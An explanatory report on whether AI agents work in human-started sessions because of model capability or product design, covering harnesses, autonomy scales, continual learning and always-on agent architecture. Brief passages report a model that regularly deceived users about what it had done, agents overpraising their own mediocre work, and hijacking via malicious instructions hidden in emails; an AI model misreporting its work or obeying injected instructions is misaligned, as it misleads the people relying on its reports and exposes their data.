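# Capability and deployed autonomy in frontier AI: why agents work in sessions that people start

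## Sessions, harnesses and the two explanations

An AI agent is a program in which a language model can take actions, such as running code, editing files or sending email, as well as write text. Most agents work in sessions. A person types a request, and the agent works on it for a few seconds or a few hours, then stops and waits for the next message. There are two main explanations for this pattern. The models may not yet be good enough to work for long without people, or they may be good enough but developers have built products that restrict them. The difference matters for predicting what comes next, because on the second view agents could become much more autonomous through a change of settings, without a new model.

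The chat products of 2022 to 2025 were almost all session-based and started by people. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT each carried out one set of actions and then waited for the next prompt. Six of the 30 products, mostly business software, could start work in response to an event such as a new email or a change in a database. In 2026, always-on agents, whose software wakes them repeatedly without a person's message, became common products, and William Hu wrote of their "resurgence" in Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026). Sessions that people start are still the usual default.

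### What happens when an agent fixes a bug

Suppose a programmer opens a coding agent, say OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, and types a request to fix some failing tests. Two pieces of software go to work. The model is the trained network, which turns an input text into an output and keeps nothing afterwards. The harness (some developers call it a scaffold) is the ordinary program around the model. It calls the model in a loop, gives it tools and memory, and controls when it starts and stops. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describe much the same procedure:

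1. The harness assembles a prompt. Along with the programmer's message it includes standing instructions, a list of the tools that the model may request, and any other context it has loaded about the project.
2. The harness sends the prompt to the model. The model returns either a message for the programmer or a request to use a tool. Here the first output might be a request to run the test suite.
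3. The harness runs the tests and appends the error output to the prompt.
4. The harness sends the whole lengthened prompt back, and the model returns its next request, perhaps a search for the relevant source files. Reading those files, editing them and rerunning the tests all mean further passes through the loop.
5. Eventually the model returns a message with no tool request in it, typically a short note on what it changed. The harness displays the note and hands control back to the programmer.

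A turn runs from the programmer's message to that closing note and can include hundreds of tool calls. A session can include many turns, because the programmer can reply and the harness will append the reply to the same transcript.

The transcript cannot grow forever, because every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens (roughly, fragments of words) that it can handle in one call, counting input and output together. When the transcript gets near the limit, both harnesses compact it, replacing it with something shorter, which loses information. Anthropic warns Claude Code's users that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may be lost, and tells them to put lasting rules in a file instead.

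When the programmer closes this session and opens a new one, the repaired code is still on disk, and so are some notes. Claude Code loads a file of project instructions that the user maintains, plus the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first, of a file of notes that the agent has saved. The new session lacks the old working context, which held the contents of the files the agent had read, the fixes it had tried and abandoned, and the reason one of them looked wrong. The harness keeps the old transcript on the programmer's computer, and the programmer can use it to reopen the old session, but a new session starts without that transcript. Fixing the bug also did not change the network's weights, the numbers set during training, so the model has learned nothing from the fix.

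In this loop, the model's own output ends a turn, and a different model might have carried on for another three hours. But a model runs only when a program calls it, so something outside the model has to make the first call. In an ordinary coding session, the harness makes that call when a person presses Enter. Engineers call whatever starts an agent its trigger, which can also be a timer. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* announced in 2026 that customers could run its hosted agents on a schedule. A model can even set its own next start if the harness gives it a tool for doing so.

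### Two meanings of "architecture"

People sometimes put the session pattern down to the "architecture" of AI systems. They could mean either of two things by this.

One explanation is the network, which has fixed weights, a limited context window and no memory between calls. The other is the system that engineers build around it, including its triggers, storage and permissions. A product team can change that system in anywhere from an afternoon to a quarter, but changing the network's properties requires a different model. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that deliberately separates the session, the harness and the model. The session is a log of everything that has happened, stored outside both the harness and the model's context window. If the harness crashes, a new one fetches the log and resumes from the last event.

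The network's lack of memory explains less about sessions than it may seem to, because the model has no memory between calls within a session either. On the fortieth call of the bug fix, the model has information about the first 39 only because the harness has sent it again. (Codex resends more than it has to. OpenAI's servers let a request refer back to an earlier response, but Bolin explains that Codex avoids this, mainly to keep every request self-contained and to serve customers who do not let OpenAI retain their data.) For the network, the gap between two sessions differs from the gap between two calls only in how much text the harness carries across.

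The limited context window is a more serious constraint. A harness can store months of history, but it can show the model only what fits in the window, so something has to select what goes in. Osmani adds in *Long-running Agents* that performance degrades steadily as the window fills, well before the hard limit. Anthropic's engineers, describing the company's hosted service, acknowledge that it is hard to know in advance which parts of the record later turns will need. So the network does not force agents into sessions, but it does require engineers to build continuity, and they can do this badly.

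*A Visual Guide to Agent Harnesses* (Grootendorst, 2026) compares four open-source harnesses, the systems that surround a model, and concludes that the same model would make a completely different agent in each. One harness is minimal, while another connects to more than 30 chat channels. The guide covers what the harnesses allow and doesn't test how well a model would perform in each.

### Four parts of autonomy

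"Autonomy" is similarly troublesome, as the field has no standard way to classify or measure it, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) observed in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) proposed one popular scale, which ranks agents by the role left to the user, from an operator who directs everything to an observer who only watches. When Staufer and colleagues applied the scale to real products, they found that a single product could span most of it, with ordinary chat at the lowest level and a "deep research" mode somewhere between the third and fifth. The scale also mostly leaves out who starts the work, since Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request.

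It is clearer to split deployed autonomy, meaning how far an agent in actual use works without human direction, into four parts:

- Duration: how long the agent works before it stops.
- Initiation: who or what starts it, whether a person's message, a timer, an outside event or the agent's own earlier decision.
- Persistence: what carries over from one session to the next.
- Permission: what the agent may do without asking.

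In practice, how long an agent works and whether a person starts it can vary independently. In March 2026 Anthropic published an engineer's account of agents that built whole applications over several hours without human help, but each build began with a person typing a short prompt. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), checking a system's health during "heartbeat checks" was among the kinds of action with the highest autonomy scores. Software typically triggers these checks at regular intervals, so no person asks for each one, and a check may take only moments.

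An agent can also persist for weeks with little permission. Prakash (2026), in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, describes one that reorders parts for a manufacturer. It gets quotes from suppliers, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order, and then waits three weeks for the goods. Comet, a browser agent from Perplexity, has high permission but does nothing until a user sends a prompt. Staufer and colleagues found that it then works through the task with no way for the user to take part.

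The harness sets initiation and permission, whatever the model. Duration and persistence depend on both the harness and the model, since the model has to stay on track for hours and write notes that are worth reading later. A developer may well choose cautious settings for initiation and permission because the model is unreliable, so these two are not necessarily matters of design alone.

### The capability explanation

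The capability explanation is that agents get little autonomy because models are not yet good or reliable enough for more. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, finds a version of this idea in a 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues, on which systems reach higher levels of autonomy as they become more capable.

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent and uncorrected, it will complete 100 steps without an error about 37% of the time and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. Real agents do correct some of their errors, for example by rerunning tests, so this calculation underestimates their success rate. But they may not correct enough. The Anthropic engineer who built those applications reported that models tend to lose coherence on lengthy tasks as the context window fills, and that agents confidently praise their own work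 even when a human can see that it is mediocre. In one test, a single agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 built a tool for making video games. The tool looked fine at first, but the game did not respond to input. Opus 4.5 is an old model by the standards of late 2026, so this is evidence about why agents worked as they did in 2025 more than about what they could do now.

A person who starts each session and reads the result will catch many failures of this kind. Take the person away and the job also gets bigger. The agent now has to notice that something needs doing, judge whether it is worth bothering anyone about, and otherwise leave things alone. Hu's account of why always-on agents came back fits this well. In Anthropic's guide he gives two reasons, and the first is that the latest models have better judgment about what users intend and when to check in with them. If agents got more autonomy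 once the models improved, then presumably the models were what had been missing. (Hu is writing for a company that sells the models, and he offers no measurement of judgment.)

### The design explanation

According to the design explanation, models can already handle more than they get to do, and the limit comes from how developers set up products, permissions and defaults. Feng and colleagues argue that these are choices, because a developer can change how often an agent must consult its user without changing the model, its tools or its environment. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it has to ask before every action, and a fairly weak agent can run unsupervised on a simple, well-defined task. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) turns this distinction into a governance scheme with one scale for what an agent can do and another for what an organization allows it to do. The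 first rating informs the second but does not determine it.

Lance Martin puts this more vividly in *Claude for long-horizon tasks* (2026), comparing the model to a light and products to the windows that let its capabilities through, so a more capable model calls for new products. If that is right, today's models have latent capacity, meaning they could do more with better harnesses, prompts or permissions and little or no further training. Anthropic's usage study reached a similar conclusion from records of real use, and used the term "deployment overhang" for autonomy that models could handle but do not exercise.

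Feng and colleagues show that developers could have chosen differently, but not that the results would have been any good. The two explanations differ mainly over what would happen if a current model were given a timer, a memory and wider permissions, with nothing else changed. It might do useful work for days, or it might drift off task and make mistakes that people would have to fix.

We can't tell which explanation is right just from a change in defaults. In February 2026, Anthropic noted that Claude Code's default settings had users approve each action by hand. By November, the documentation listed a different starting mode for interactive terminal sessions, in which an automatic classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones without asking the user. Given these dates, Anthropic may have reversed what was a product decision, or better models or a better classifier may have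 made the new default safe enough to ship.

### Other causes, and a mixed case

Some candidate causes would hold back even a fully capable agent, and cost is the most obvious. In the Anthropic experiment with the game-making tool, a harness with separate planning, building and checking agents produced a game that worked, but it cost more than 20 times as much as the single agent. Costs are falling fast. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cost 78% less per solved task than Opus 5 on one benchmark of long coding tasks. But cost per solved task also partly measures capability, because a model that fails less often spends less on failed attempts.

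Weak demand is another possible explanation. Feng and colleagues point out that people may value doing some tasks themselves even when an agent could do them, for instance to learn a skill. They add that leaving the user out of high-stakes work can make it unclear who is accountable for a mistake, and can have legal consequences. Trust may also matter, since Anthropic found that people gradually let Claude Code act without manual approval more often as they gained experience with it. If factors like these limit how people use agents, agents could go on working in short, supervised sessions for some time after both the models and the products are ready for more autonomy.

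The hardest case to fit into either explanation is a design choice that responds to a capability limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work prematurely as it approached its context limit, a behavior that Anthropic's engineers say is sometimes called "context anxiety". They responded by adding resets to the harness. A reset clears the context window and starts a fresh agent with a structured handover from the last one. When they ran the same harness on the next model, Claude Opus 4.5, the behavior had disappeared and the resets were "dead weight". The same resets are therefore explained by capability for Sonnet 4.5 but by design for Opus 4.5. The engineers argue that harnesses encode assumptions about what the model cannot do, and that these assumptions become outdated as models improve.

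The habit of waiting for a person, or of asking before each action, could be a stale assumption of this kind or one that still holds. To find out, someone has to remove the restriction and watch what a current model does, which is fiddly work. The Anthropic engineer first tried to simplify the application-building harness by cutting many parts at once, but the result performed worse than the original and it was hard to tell which parts had mattered. Removing one part at a time went better. With Claude Opus 4.6, the engineer dropped the rule that split the work into short sprints but kept the separate planning step. Without that step, the agent started building before it had a specification and produced a less complete application.

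## Arguments for treating autonomy as a design decision, and replies

Feng and colleagues make the most developed argument for the design explanation. They argue that developers choose how autonomous an agent is, and define autonomy as the extent to which the developer designed the agent to operate without the user's involvement.

### One agent at five levels

Their case rests on a thought experiment. They take a single agent, with the same model, tools and environment throughout, and give it the same research task about the use of generative AI in the United States. Then they describe a version of it for each of the five levels on their scale:

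1. Operator. The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search queries, summarizes a report when the user asks for it, and offers code completions.
2. Collaborator. The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. They split the work, with the agent reading reports while the user analyzes data, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time.
3. Consultant. The agent does the work and asks for the user's views, for instance on which literature to explore further. The user can comment, pause the agent or have it redo a step, but cannot take over.
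4. Approver. The agent asks only when it gets stuck, as at a login page, or when it needs sign-off on a decision such as the format of the report.
5. Observer. The agent goes from the request to a finished report by itself. The user can read its activity log and press an emergency off switch.

All five versions have the same model, tools and environment, which together determine what the agent can do. So the agent's ability does not determine its autonomy, and the developer has to choose a level.

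This is hard to deny for moves down the scale. It is less clear what the thought experiment establishes about moves up, because a developer can always build the observer version by removing the user, however bad the resulting report. Feng and colleagues simply describe an agent that does well at every level, and they concede that in a real agent small errors can compound when nobody intervenes. They also count an agent whose only tool is a calculator as highly autonomous if it runs constantly in the background and processes sums without supervision, although it can do almost nothing.

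*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, had earlier made a more cautious version of the point. Its scale ties higher autonomy to greater capability, but people may still prefer a lower level of autonomy for a particular task, for safety or other reasons. On this view, capability limits how much autonomy is possible, and people choose a level within that limit. The calculator example suggests that the limit depends heavily on the task.

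Neither paper shows that today's agents have less autonomy than they could handle. Developers can evidently set autonomy below capability, just as a speed limiter can hold any car to 60 miles an hour, but a car doing 60 may just have a weak engine. Whether developers *have* set autonomy below capability is an empirical question that the thought experiment doesn't help answer.

Feng and colleagues propose a test that could help, called an assisted evaluation. The tester picks a pass mark and first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. An agent that reaches the pass mark on all of them gets level 5. Otherwise the tester runs the tasks again while giving approvals, then again while also giving advice, and so on until the agent passes. The amount of help it needed determines its level.

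The test Feng and colleagues propose measures something different from their definition of autonomy. A better model in the same harness will need less help and so be rated at a higher level, even though nobody has made a new design decision. The test gives the highest level at which the agent is good enough. If that level were well above the one at which the product actually runs, across many products, this would be good evidence for the design explanation. Feng and colleagues sketch the procedure but do not run it.

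They also make a useful point about existing safety tests. Some AI companies treat a model's ability to earn money by itself as a risk threshold. Suppose one agent can do this, and another fails only because it has to wait for a user's approval. The test would rate the second agent as safer, yet a user who clicks "approve" would get the same result from either. So a low level of autonomy can, in principle, hide a good deal of ability.

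### Risk as a reason to hold back

Developers might also choose a low level of autonomy on purpose. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), four researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, argue that developers should. They say that risks to people increase as users give up more control, and that keeping some human control gives a better balance of risk and benefit. They conclude that nobody should build fully autonomous agents. If developers took this advice, they would restrain even a very capable model, so the low autonomy of their products would be weak evidence of what the model could do.

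The claim that risk rises with autonomy comes from analysis rather than a count of incidents. Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about agents from product pages, industry surveys, case studies and news reports. They sorted the benefits and risks under values such as accuracy, efficiency and privacy, then judged how each changed as a system moved up a five-step scale of autonomy.

That scale ranks systems by how much of the program the model controls. In the simplest system, the program prints the model's output. Further up, the model chooses between branches of the program, then picks tools, then decides whether to keep going. At the top, it writes and runs new code. The sample code for this level takes a user's request as its input, so an agent could be "fully autonomous" in this sense and still do nothing until someone sends a request. The advice is mainly about permission, and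 a company could follow it fully while running agents on timers all night.

The industry also does not appear to have taken the advice. Coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code are at or near the top of the scale because they routinely write and run new code, although within limits that people set.

Some of the risks in the paper are about capability. Mitchell and colleagues worry that inaccurate models will make cascading errors over many steps, but they grant that more autonomy makes an accurate system more useful. A developer who holds an agent back for fear of such errors is responding to a weakness in the model, as the capability explanation predicts. In a hijacking, by contrast, a malicious outsider gets an agent to leak confidential information, and the damage depends largely on what the agent can access. A more skillful model would not remove that worry unless it was also harder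 to hijack.

### How much a better harness could add

On online forums, AI safety researchers often present the design explanation as a claim about overhang, meaning that existing models could do much more in better harnesses and that testers underestimate how much more. People keep finding better prompts and harnesses for a model after its release, and even an hour spent learning to write prompts can improve results. A test measures only what the testers managed to get the model to do. Treating the result as an upper limit means believing that the testers are better at drawing out the model's abilities than every engineer who will work with it over the next several years.

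Skeptics reply that work on harnesses has had disappointing results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked hard on harnesses for its own tasks and beat many of the commercial ones of the time. One skeptic argued that METR still gained little compared with waiting six months for a better-trained model. The same skeptic pointed to SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, on which Claude Opus 4 scored 67% with a minimal harness and 74% without that restriction.

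This reply seems right about benchmarks of that kind, but it compares two rates of improvement, not the size of the overhang at a given moment. A harness could add less than the next model will and still add enough to let an agent run unattended. Bug fixes also have a clear goal and fit into one session, so a harness's timers and long-term memory have little chance to help. Companies that sell coding harnesses don't usually advertise SWE-bench scores, which suggests that they are trying to improve something else.

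The skeptic accepted one kind of overhang. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, showed that more training could bring out much more ability than people had expected. But bringing out that ability takes a training run, which produces a different model, so a product team cannot do it by changing a setting. These exchanges date from the time of Claude Opus 4, and later experiments that keep the model fixed and change the software are better evidence than either side had then.

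### Learning on the job

The most serious argument on the capability side is that models do not learn from their work. Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on the *Dwarkesh Podcast*, spent perhaps a hundred hours or more building small language-model tools to help produce the show. He rated the models five out of ten at simple jobs such as tidying transcripts and picking out clips, but he was more bothered that they did not improve with use.

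Patel argued that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practice. A model can do some of this within a session. When he co-wrote an essay with one and replaced its bad paragraphs with his own, it began to make good suggestions after about four paragraphs, but it lost that feel for his style when the session ended. He thought written notes were a poor substitute for this kind of learning, like teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and handing the next one a page of instructions. Even in coding, he had seen Claude Code undo a hard-won optimization because the summary of the earlier transcript left out the reason for it.

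Applied to sessions, the argument would be roughly that an employee is worth keeping for months because they get better at the job, but current models do not, so a developer loses little by ending a session and starting a new one. Patel's own conclusion was about employment. He expected less than a quarter of white-collar employment to disappear if AI progress stopped, and he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person does.

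Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, blamed much of this on the user, calling it a "Skill Issue". He suggested that if a few paragraphs of Patel's edits taught the model his style, Patel could begin every session with a curated set of them. Programmers could explain an optimization in a code comment, where any later session would find it, though Mowshowitz said he did not know whether this worked yet. He added that employers spend years training people, and that Patel's hundred hours were little compared with the work someone could put into adapting a model to one job.

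Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose reply Mowshowitz reprinted, partly supported both sides. He thought that simple fine-tuning (further training on examples of the job) and a bit of reinforcement learning (training by rewarding success) would solve the problem for Patel's podcast chores, but that nobody had deployed this as an easy feature, which would make it a gap in the product. But he thought that most useful tasks ran into some other limit first. In software engineering, the models of mid-2025 could not match a person given three hours, typically because they were bad agents or got confused.

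People at the AI companies disagreed as well. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, sided with Patel. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the problem might be easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

Patel thought the labs' own spending was evidence against the optimists. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments to teach models to use a web browser or Excel. He argued that this would be pointless if models could soon learn such things on the job. But the training could well be worth paying for even if each copy of a model could learn for itself, because a lab trains a skill once and then runs it in millions of copies. Patel expected labs to release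 something under the name of continual learning in 2026, with the human-level version perhaps another five to ten years away.

### What happened in 2026

The problem was still unsolved in September 2026. For *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) talked to John Schulman, Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill, who work on training models. *我们距离RSI还有多远*, 张's Chinese report of the conversation, gives O'Neill's account of what goes wrong. The maker of the coding tool Cursor can test its Composer model every five hours and deploy the new version if it has improved. But when someone tries to do this in small batches for a single company or task, the model begins to lose general abilities after hundreds of small fine-tuning updates, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Reinforcement learning does less damage because it changes the weights very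 little, but for the same reason it adds little new knowledge.

This supports the capability explanation, because a product team cannot fix forgetting with better settings. Notes have improved in the meantime, though, partly because the models have, since the model has to judge when a note saved by the harness matters. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a forum post, reports that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, treated notes at the start of its context window as important even when they had nothing to do with the task, while Claude ignored an irrelevant one. The post predicts that better memory and longer usable context will make this makeshift kind of learning quite useful over 2026 and 2027.

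By November 2026 Patel expected AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel, 2026). Earlier in the year he would have said this would take the better part of a decade. He still thought AI was limited in its ability to learn, and remarked in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". His forecast changed because he had come to expect AI to automate AI research and so remove this limitation.

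Even if he is right, the lack of learning explains only part of the session pattern. A model with fixed weights can run on a timer, as always-on agents do, and reread its notes each time it starts, so it doesn't have to wait for a person's message. The lack of learning does make an agent less valuable by its sixth month, when a human assistant would know the job and the agent has only its files. It may also keep people involved, since somebody has to repeat the corrections the agent doesn't retain. Learning includes both remembering facts and acquiring skills. Notes can handle remembering facts, which is mostly what an agent watching an inbox needs, but acquiring a skill such as video editing may require changing the weights.

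### Slow organizations

Patel began his 2025 essay by arguing that language models' lack of fundamental abilities, rather than stodgy management, had kept large companies from rebuilding their work around them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put much more weight on organizations. They regard AI as transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the speed of human and organizational change will do more than capabilities to set the pace of social change. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years because of regulation and safety risks. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

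Applied to agents, the idea would be that a bank has a person start and check each run because its procedures were written that way and its auditors expect it. Even if the model were excellent and the product could start runs on a timer, the bank would leave the timer off. This seems plausible for banks and hospitals. It explains the products themselves less well, because a developer can change a default in a single release, and always-on agents went from rare to common within about a year. Kapoor and colleagues are also writing about society as a whole, and do not claim to explain why a chatbot waits for a message.

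They also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with easily checked answers and how well it does on open-ended ones, which would favor the capability explanation. When they first tested leading agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. They plan to repeat the tests with better models and harnesses, so this result may not last long. Patel draws a different lesson from the same contrast, since he thinks AI research has plenty of measures that a computer can check, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

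The distinction matters especially for initiation, because deciding what is worth doing, with nobody to ask, is among the most open-ended kinds of work. Millidge argued similarly in the September discussion that an AI directing itself has to propose a goal, pursue it, judge the result and propose another, and keep this up for a long time without going badly wrong.

### Is reliability a capability?

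People who agree about how models behave sometimes disagree about whether the models are "capable" of more autonomy, because they differ on whether an agent that usually succeeds but fails unpredictably has that ability. A paper by Kapoor, Narayanan and others, as reported by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), suggests that developers should measure reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged behind.

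Two agents with the same accuracy can need different amounts of checking. Suppose a company has 100 kinds of routine job, each of which comes up once a day, and two agents that both succeed 90% of the time. One agent always fails at the same ten jobs and never fails at the rest. The other has a 10% chance of failing at any job on any day. Over a 30-day month, the first agent completes 90 of the 100 jobs without failure. The second can be expected to do so for only about four, since 0.9³⁰ is about 0.04. The company could give the first agent the 90 jobs it always completes and stop checking them, but it would have to check everything the second agent did.

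Suppose two agents can both do a task on a good attempt, but only the first can do it dependably. Making the second wait for a human check is a design decision if capability means what a model can do on a good attempt. If capability requires dependability, the second agent lacks an ability that the first has. Whether an agent counts as capable also depends on the job people have in mind. The programmer Simon Willison noted that when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy talks about agents, he means something like an employee or intern you might hire. Karpathy said in October 2025 that agents could not yet do that kind of work.

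In explaining why agents work in sessions, it makes more sense to count reliability as a capability, because the dispute is about whether an agent could manage without a person, and an agent whose every result needs checking could not. But this reliability depends on both the model and the harness. A harness can run tests, retry a failed step or have a second agent review the work, and each of these can make a system built on an erratic model steadier. If these measures are enough to let an existing model work unattended, then the model had latent capacity and the design explanation is right about it. A better model is needed if the existing one still fails at random in the best harness that anyone can build.

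## How always-on agents are built

Always-on agents also work in sessions. According to Anthropic's guide to building them, from November 13, 2026, "always on" only describes how the product feels to its user. The agent is asleep most of the time. An event wakes it, and it works in an ordinary session until it finishes the task. It then saves information about what happened and goes back to sleep. Each stretch of work is called a run. Cloudflare, which hosts agents for other companies, likewise describes always-on agents in *Long-running agents* as lasting identities rather than processes that run continuously.

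### One event, from arrival to sleep

The guide lists five parts that engineers build around the model: an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox. Sean Chen wrote Waku, a small open-source assistant, partly so that people could read its code. It has the same five parts and shows some details that the guide leaves out.

Suppose an agent like this handles email for a freelance photographer. At 2 a.m. a client in another time zone asks to move Friday's shoot to Monday.

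**Event inbox.** The email service notifies the agent's software by calling a web address. A small program writes the event to a list called the inbox, usually a database table, and a background program reads the list and starts the run. Letting the call start the agent directly would be simpler, but Anthropic warns that two events arriving together could start competing runs and that a crash could lose an event. The inbox also tracks the status of each event and can drop duplicates, so if the email service sends the same notice twice, the client gets only one reply.

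**Memory.** The background program opens a session, and the harness loads what it has stored about the photographer. Waku keeps facts, past episodes and learned procedures in a single file. One step decides whether something is worth remembering, and another decides what to keep. In Chen's example, a user mentions that Alex prefers morning meetings, then quits and restarts the program. When the user then asks it to arrange a catch-up with Alex on Friday, the agent books it for 9 a.m.

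**Permissions.** The run uses the same loop of model calls and tool calls that a coding agent uses to fix a bug. The model checks the calendar and drafts a reply that accepts Monday. Sending the reply would affect someone else, so the harness pauses the run and asks the photographer, who is asleep, for approval. When she approves the draft at 7:30, her approval arrives in the inbox like any other event. The model does nothing during the five-and-a-half-hour wait, and no program has to keep running.

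**Outbox.** The harness puts the approved reply in an outbox, which sends it once and records that it was sent. Without that record, an agent that crashed just after sending a message could send it to the client again when it restarted. The outbox also affects how often the agent interrupts people. *Introducing Pizza Bot, an open source inbox for AI agents* describes an application that AWS built to manage these interruptions. Its agents work in the background and return to the user only when they have finished or are stuck.

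**Timers.** Before the run ends, the model might set a timer for Sunday evening to check that the studio is free on Monday. When the timer goes off, it puts an event in the inbox, and the agent starts a new run without a message from anyone.

Most of this is ordinary software, such as database tables and background programs, which engineers used long before language models existed. The model decides whether Monday is really fine, whether the matter can wait until morning, what to write down, and when to run again. Even if a developer builds all five parts correctly, the model can still make a bad decision, such as accepting a shoot on the photographer's wedding anniversary.

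### The same loop, with better models

According to the guide, always-on agents run on the same core loop as other agents and differ in the architecture around it. This favors the explanation that agents work in sessions because of how they are designed, since building always-on agents did not require a new kind of neural network.

A programmer can build an always-on agent at home. Claude Code usually waits for someone to type, but *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (Holloran, 2026) describes a Mac mini that uses a timer to start a session five times a day. The agent sorts through reported issues, repairs failing tests and builds features that Holloran requested the night before.

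The guide also says the resurgence of always-on agents is "largely due to recent model advancements", which favors the capability explanation. It cites both better judgment and lower cost. With Claude Opus 5.5, the cost per solved task fell by 40% on typical workloads and by about twice as much on long coding tasks, which are closer to the work always-on agents are meant to do. The word "resurgence" also implies that people had built such agents before and lost interest, even though timers and databases were already available.

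The two statements are compatible, because the design may have been available for years and the models may only recently have become good enough to make it worth using. But some people were evidently keen to run always-on agents on the models of early 2026, well before Opus 5.5. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* reports that OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, gained more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, a site for sharing code, within its first week in late January 2026. Stars show interest and don't measure useful work, though one developer, AJ Stuyvenberg, reported that the agent got $4,200 off the price of a car by handling emails with dealers over several days.

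OpenAI's choice of model for its always-on agents, called dots, suggests that the model itself matters. The day before it launched dots in September, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that dots run on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI says is much better aligned. Such deception matters more when nobody is watching the agent, because the user may have only the agent's own report to go on.

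### Surviving for weeks

The harness can usually restart a five-minute run that crashes, but a three-week task is harder to restart because the agent may already have placed an order. Engineers increasingly handle this with durable execution. As *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* defines it, the software running the agent records the result of every step that interacts with the outside world. After a failure, the program runs again, skips completed steps, and rebuilds its state from the record.

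Prakash's agent for reordering a manufacturer's parts shows how this could work:

1. The stock of a part falls below its reserve level. The agent asks suppliers for quotes, and the software records each answer.
2. The model picks a supplier, and the agent asks the procurement manager to approve the price. The software records the choice and the request, and the program can then shut down.
3. The next day the server restarts. A new process runs the program from the beginning, but where the program would ask for quotes, it finds the recorded ones and uses those. It reuses the model's recorded choice as well, which matters because a model may answer differently the second time. The program gets back to the point where it was waiting for the manager and stops again.
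4. The manager approves. The program places the order, records that it has done so, and waits three weeks for the goods.

Replaying the record takes more work as it grows. Abdelrahman (2026), in *Durable execution without history replay*, describes a system he built that instead saves the program's exact position at certain points and restores it directly. Either way, the program recovers only what it has saved. On Cloudflare's service, stored data and schedules survive a restart, but variables in memory and half-finished downloads do not.

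Developers can add crash recovery to agents that lack it. Vercel's *Making every harness durable* presents a software layer that lets Claude Code and Codex sessions survive crashes and timeouts. Earendil makes the coding agent Pi, which runs in a terminal for one person. If the process dies, that person looks at what happened and tells Pi to continue. *Pi Durable* (2026) describes the company's experimental package, which recovers from failures itself and lets several people direct the same agent. Software can therefore take over crash recovery from the user without any change to the model.

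Running always-on agents well takes work. ClawBeat's *Why We Handed Our Agent’s Infrastructure to Anthropic* (2026) summarizes the experience of Every, a company that ran dozens of OpenClaw agents on rented machines. Its engineers had to keep watching the agents, fix crashes by hand and renew expired logins, and the agents' conversations reset every day. Every eventually moved to Anthropic's hosted service. A smarter model in the same setup would not have fixed these problems, so they are fairly good evidence that engineering, as well as model quality, had been keeping agents from running for long.

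Prakash writes in a heading that "durable is not the same as correct". If the model misreads an order for 1,000 bolts as one for 10,000, the record will preserve the mistake through every restart. The recorded quotes may also be out of date by the time the manager approves one, and the supplier may raise the price even after the agent has placed the order.

Retries can duplicate actions. If the order reaches the supplier but the confirmation gets lost, the software has no record of success and tries again. The supplier may then ship two lots of bolts unless the order carries a number that lets it spot the repeat. Memory can spread errors too, because a false note from the first week, or a malicious instruction hidden in a supplier's email, may end up in the prompt in the third. Durable execution lets long-running work continue after machines fail, but it doesn't keep the model from losing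 track of the task, and it gives a bad decision more time to do damage.

### What companies had released by December 2026

Some products add new triggers to existing agents. Tech Times' *Claude Managed Agents Add Cron Schedules and Credential Vaults* (2026) reports that Anthropic released scheduled runs for its hosted agents in public beta on June 9, 2026, along with a store for passwords and keys that the agents never see in plain text. The consultancy HatchWorks describes Scheduled Tasks in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, which run hourly, daily or weekly. It also describes Routines in Claude Code, which can start on a schedule, on a call from another program, or on an event in GitHub such as a proposed code change. HatchWorks notes that these features use the same underlying model but change when the work starts and who starts it.

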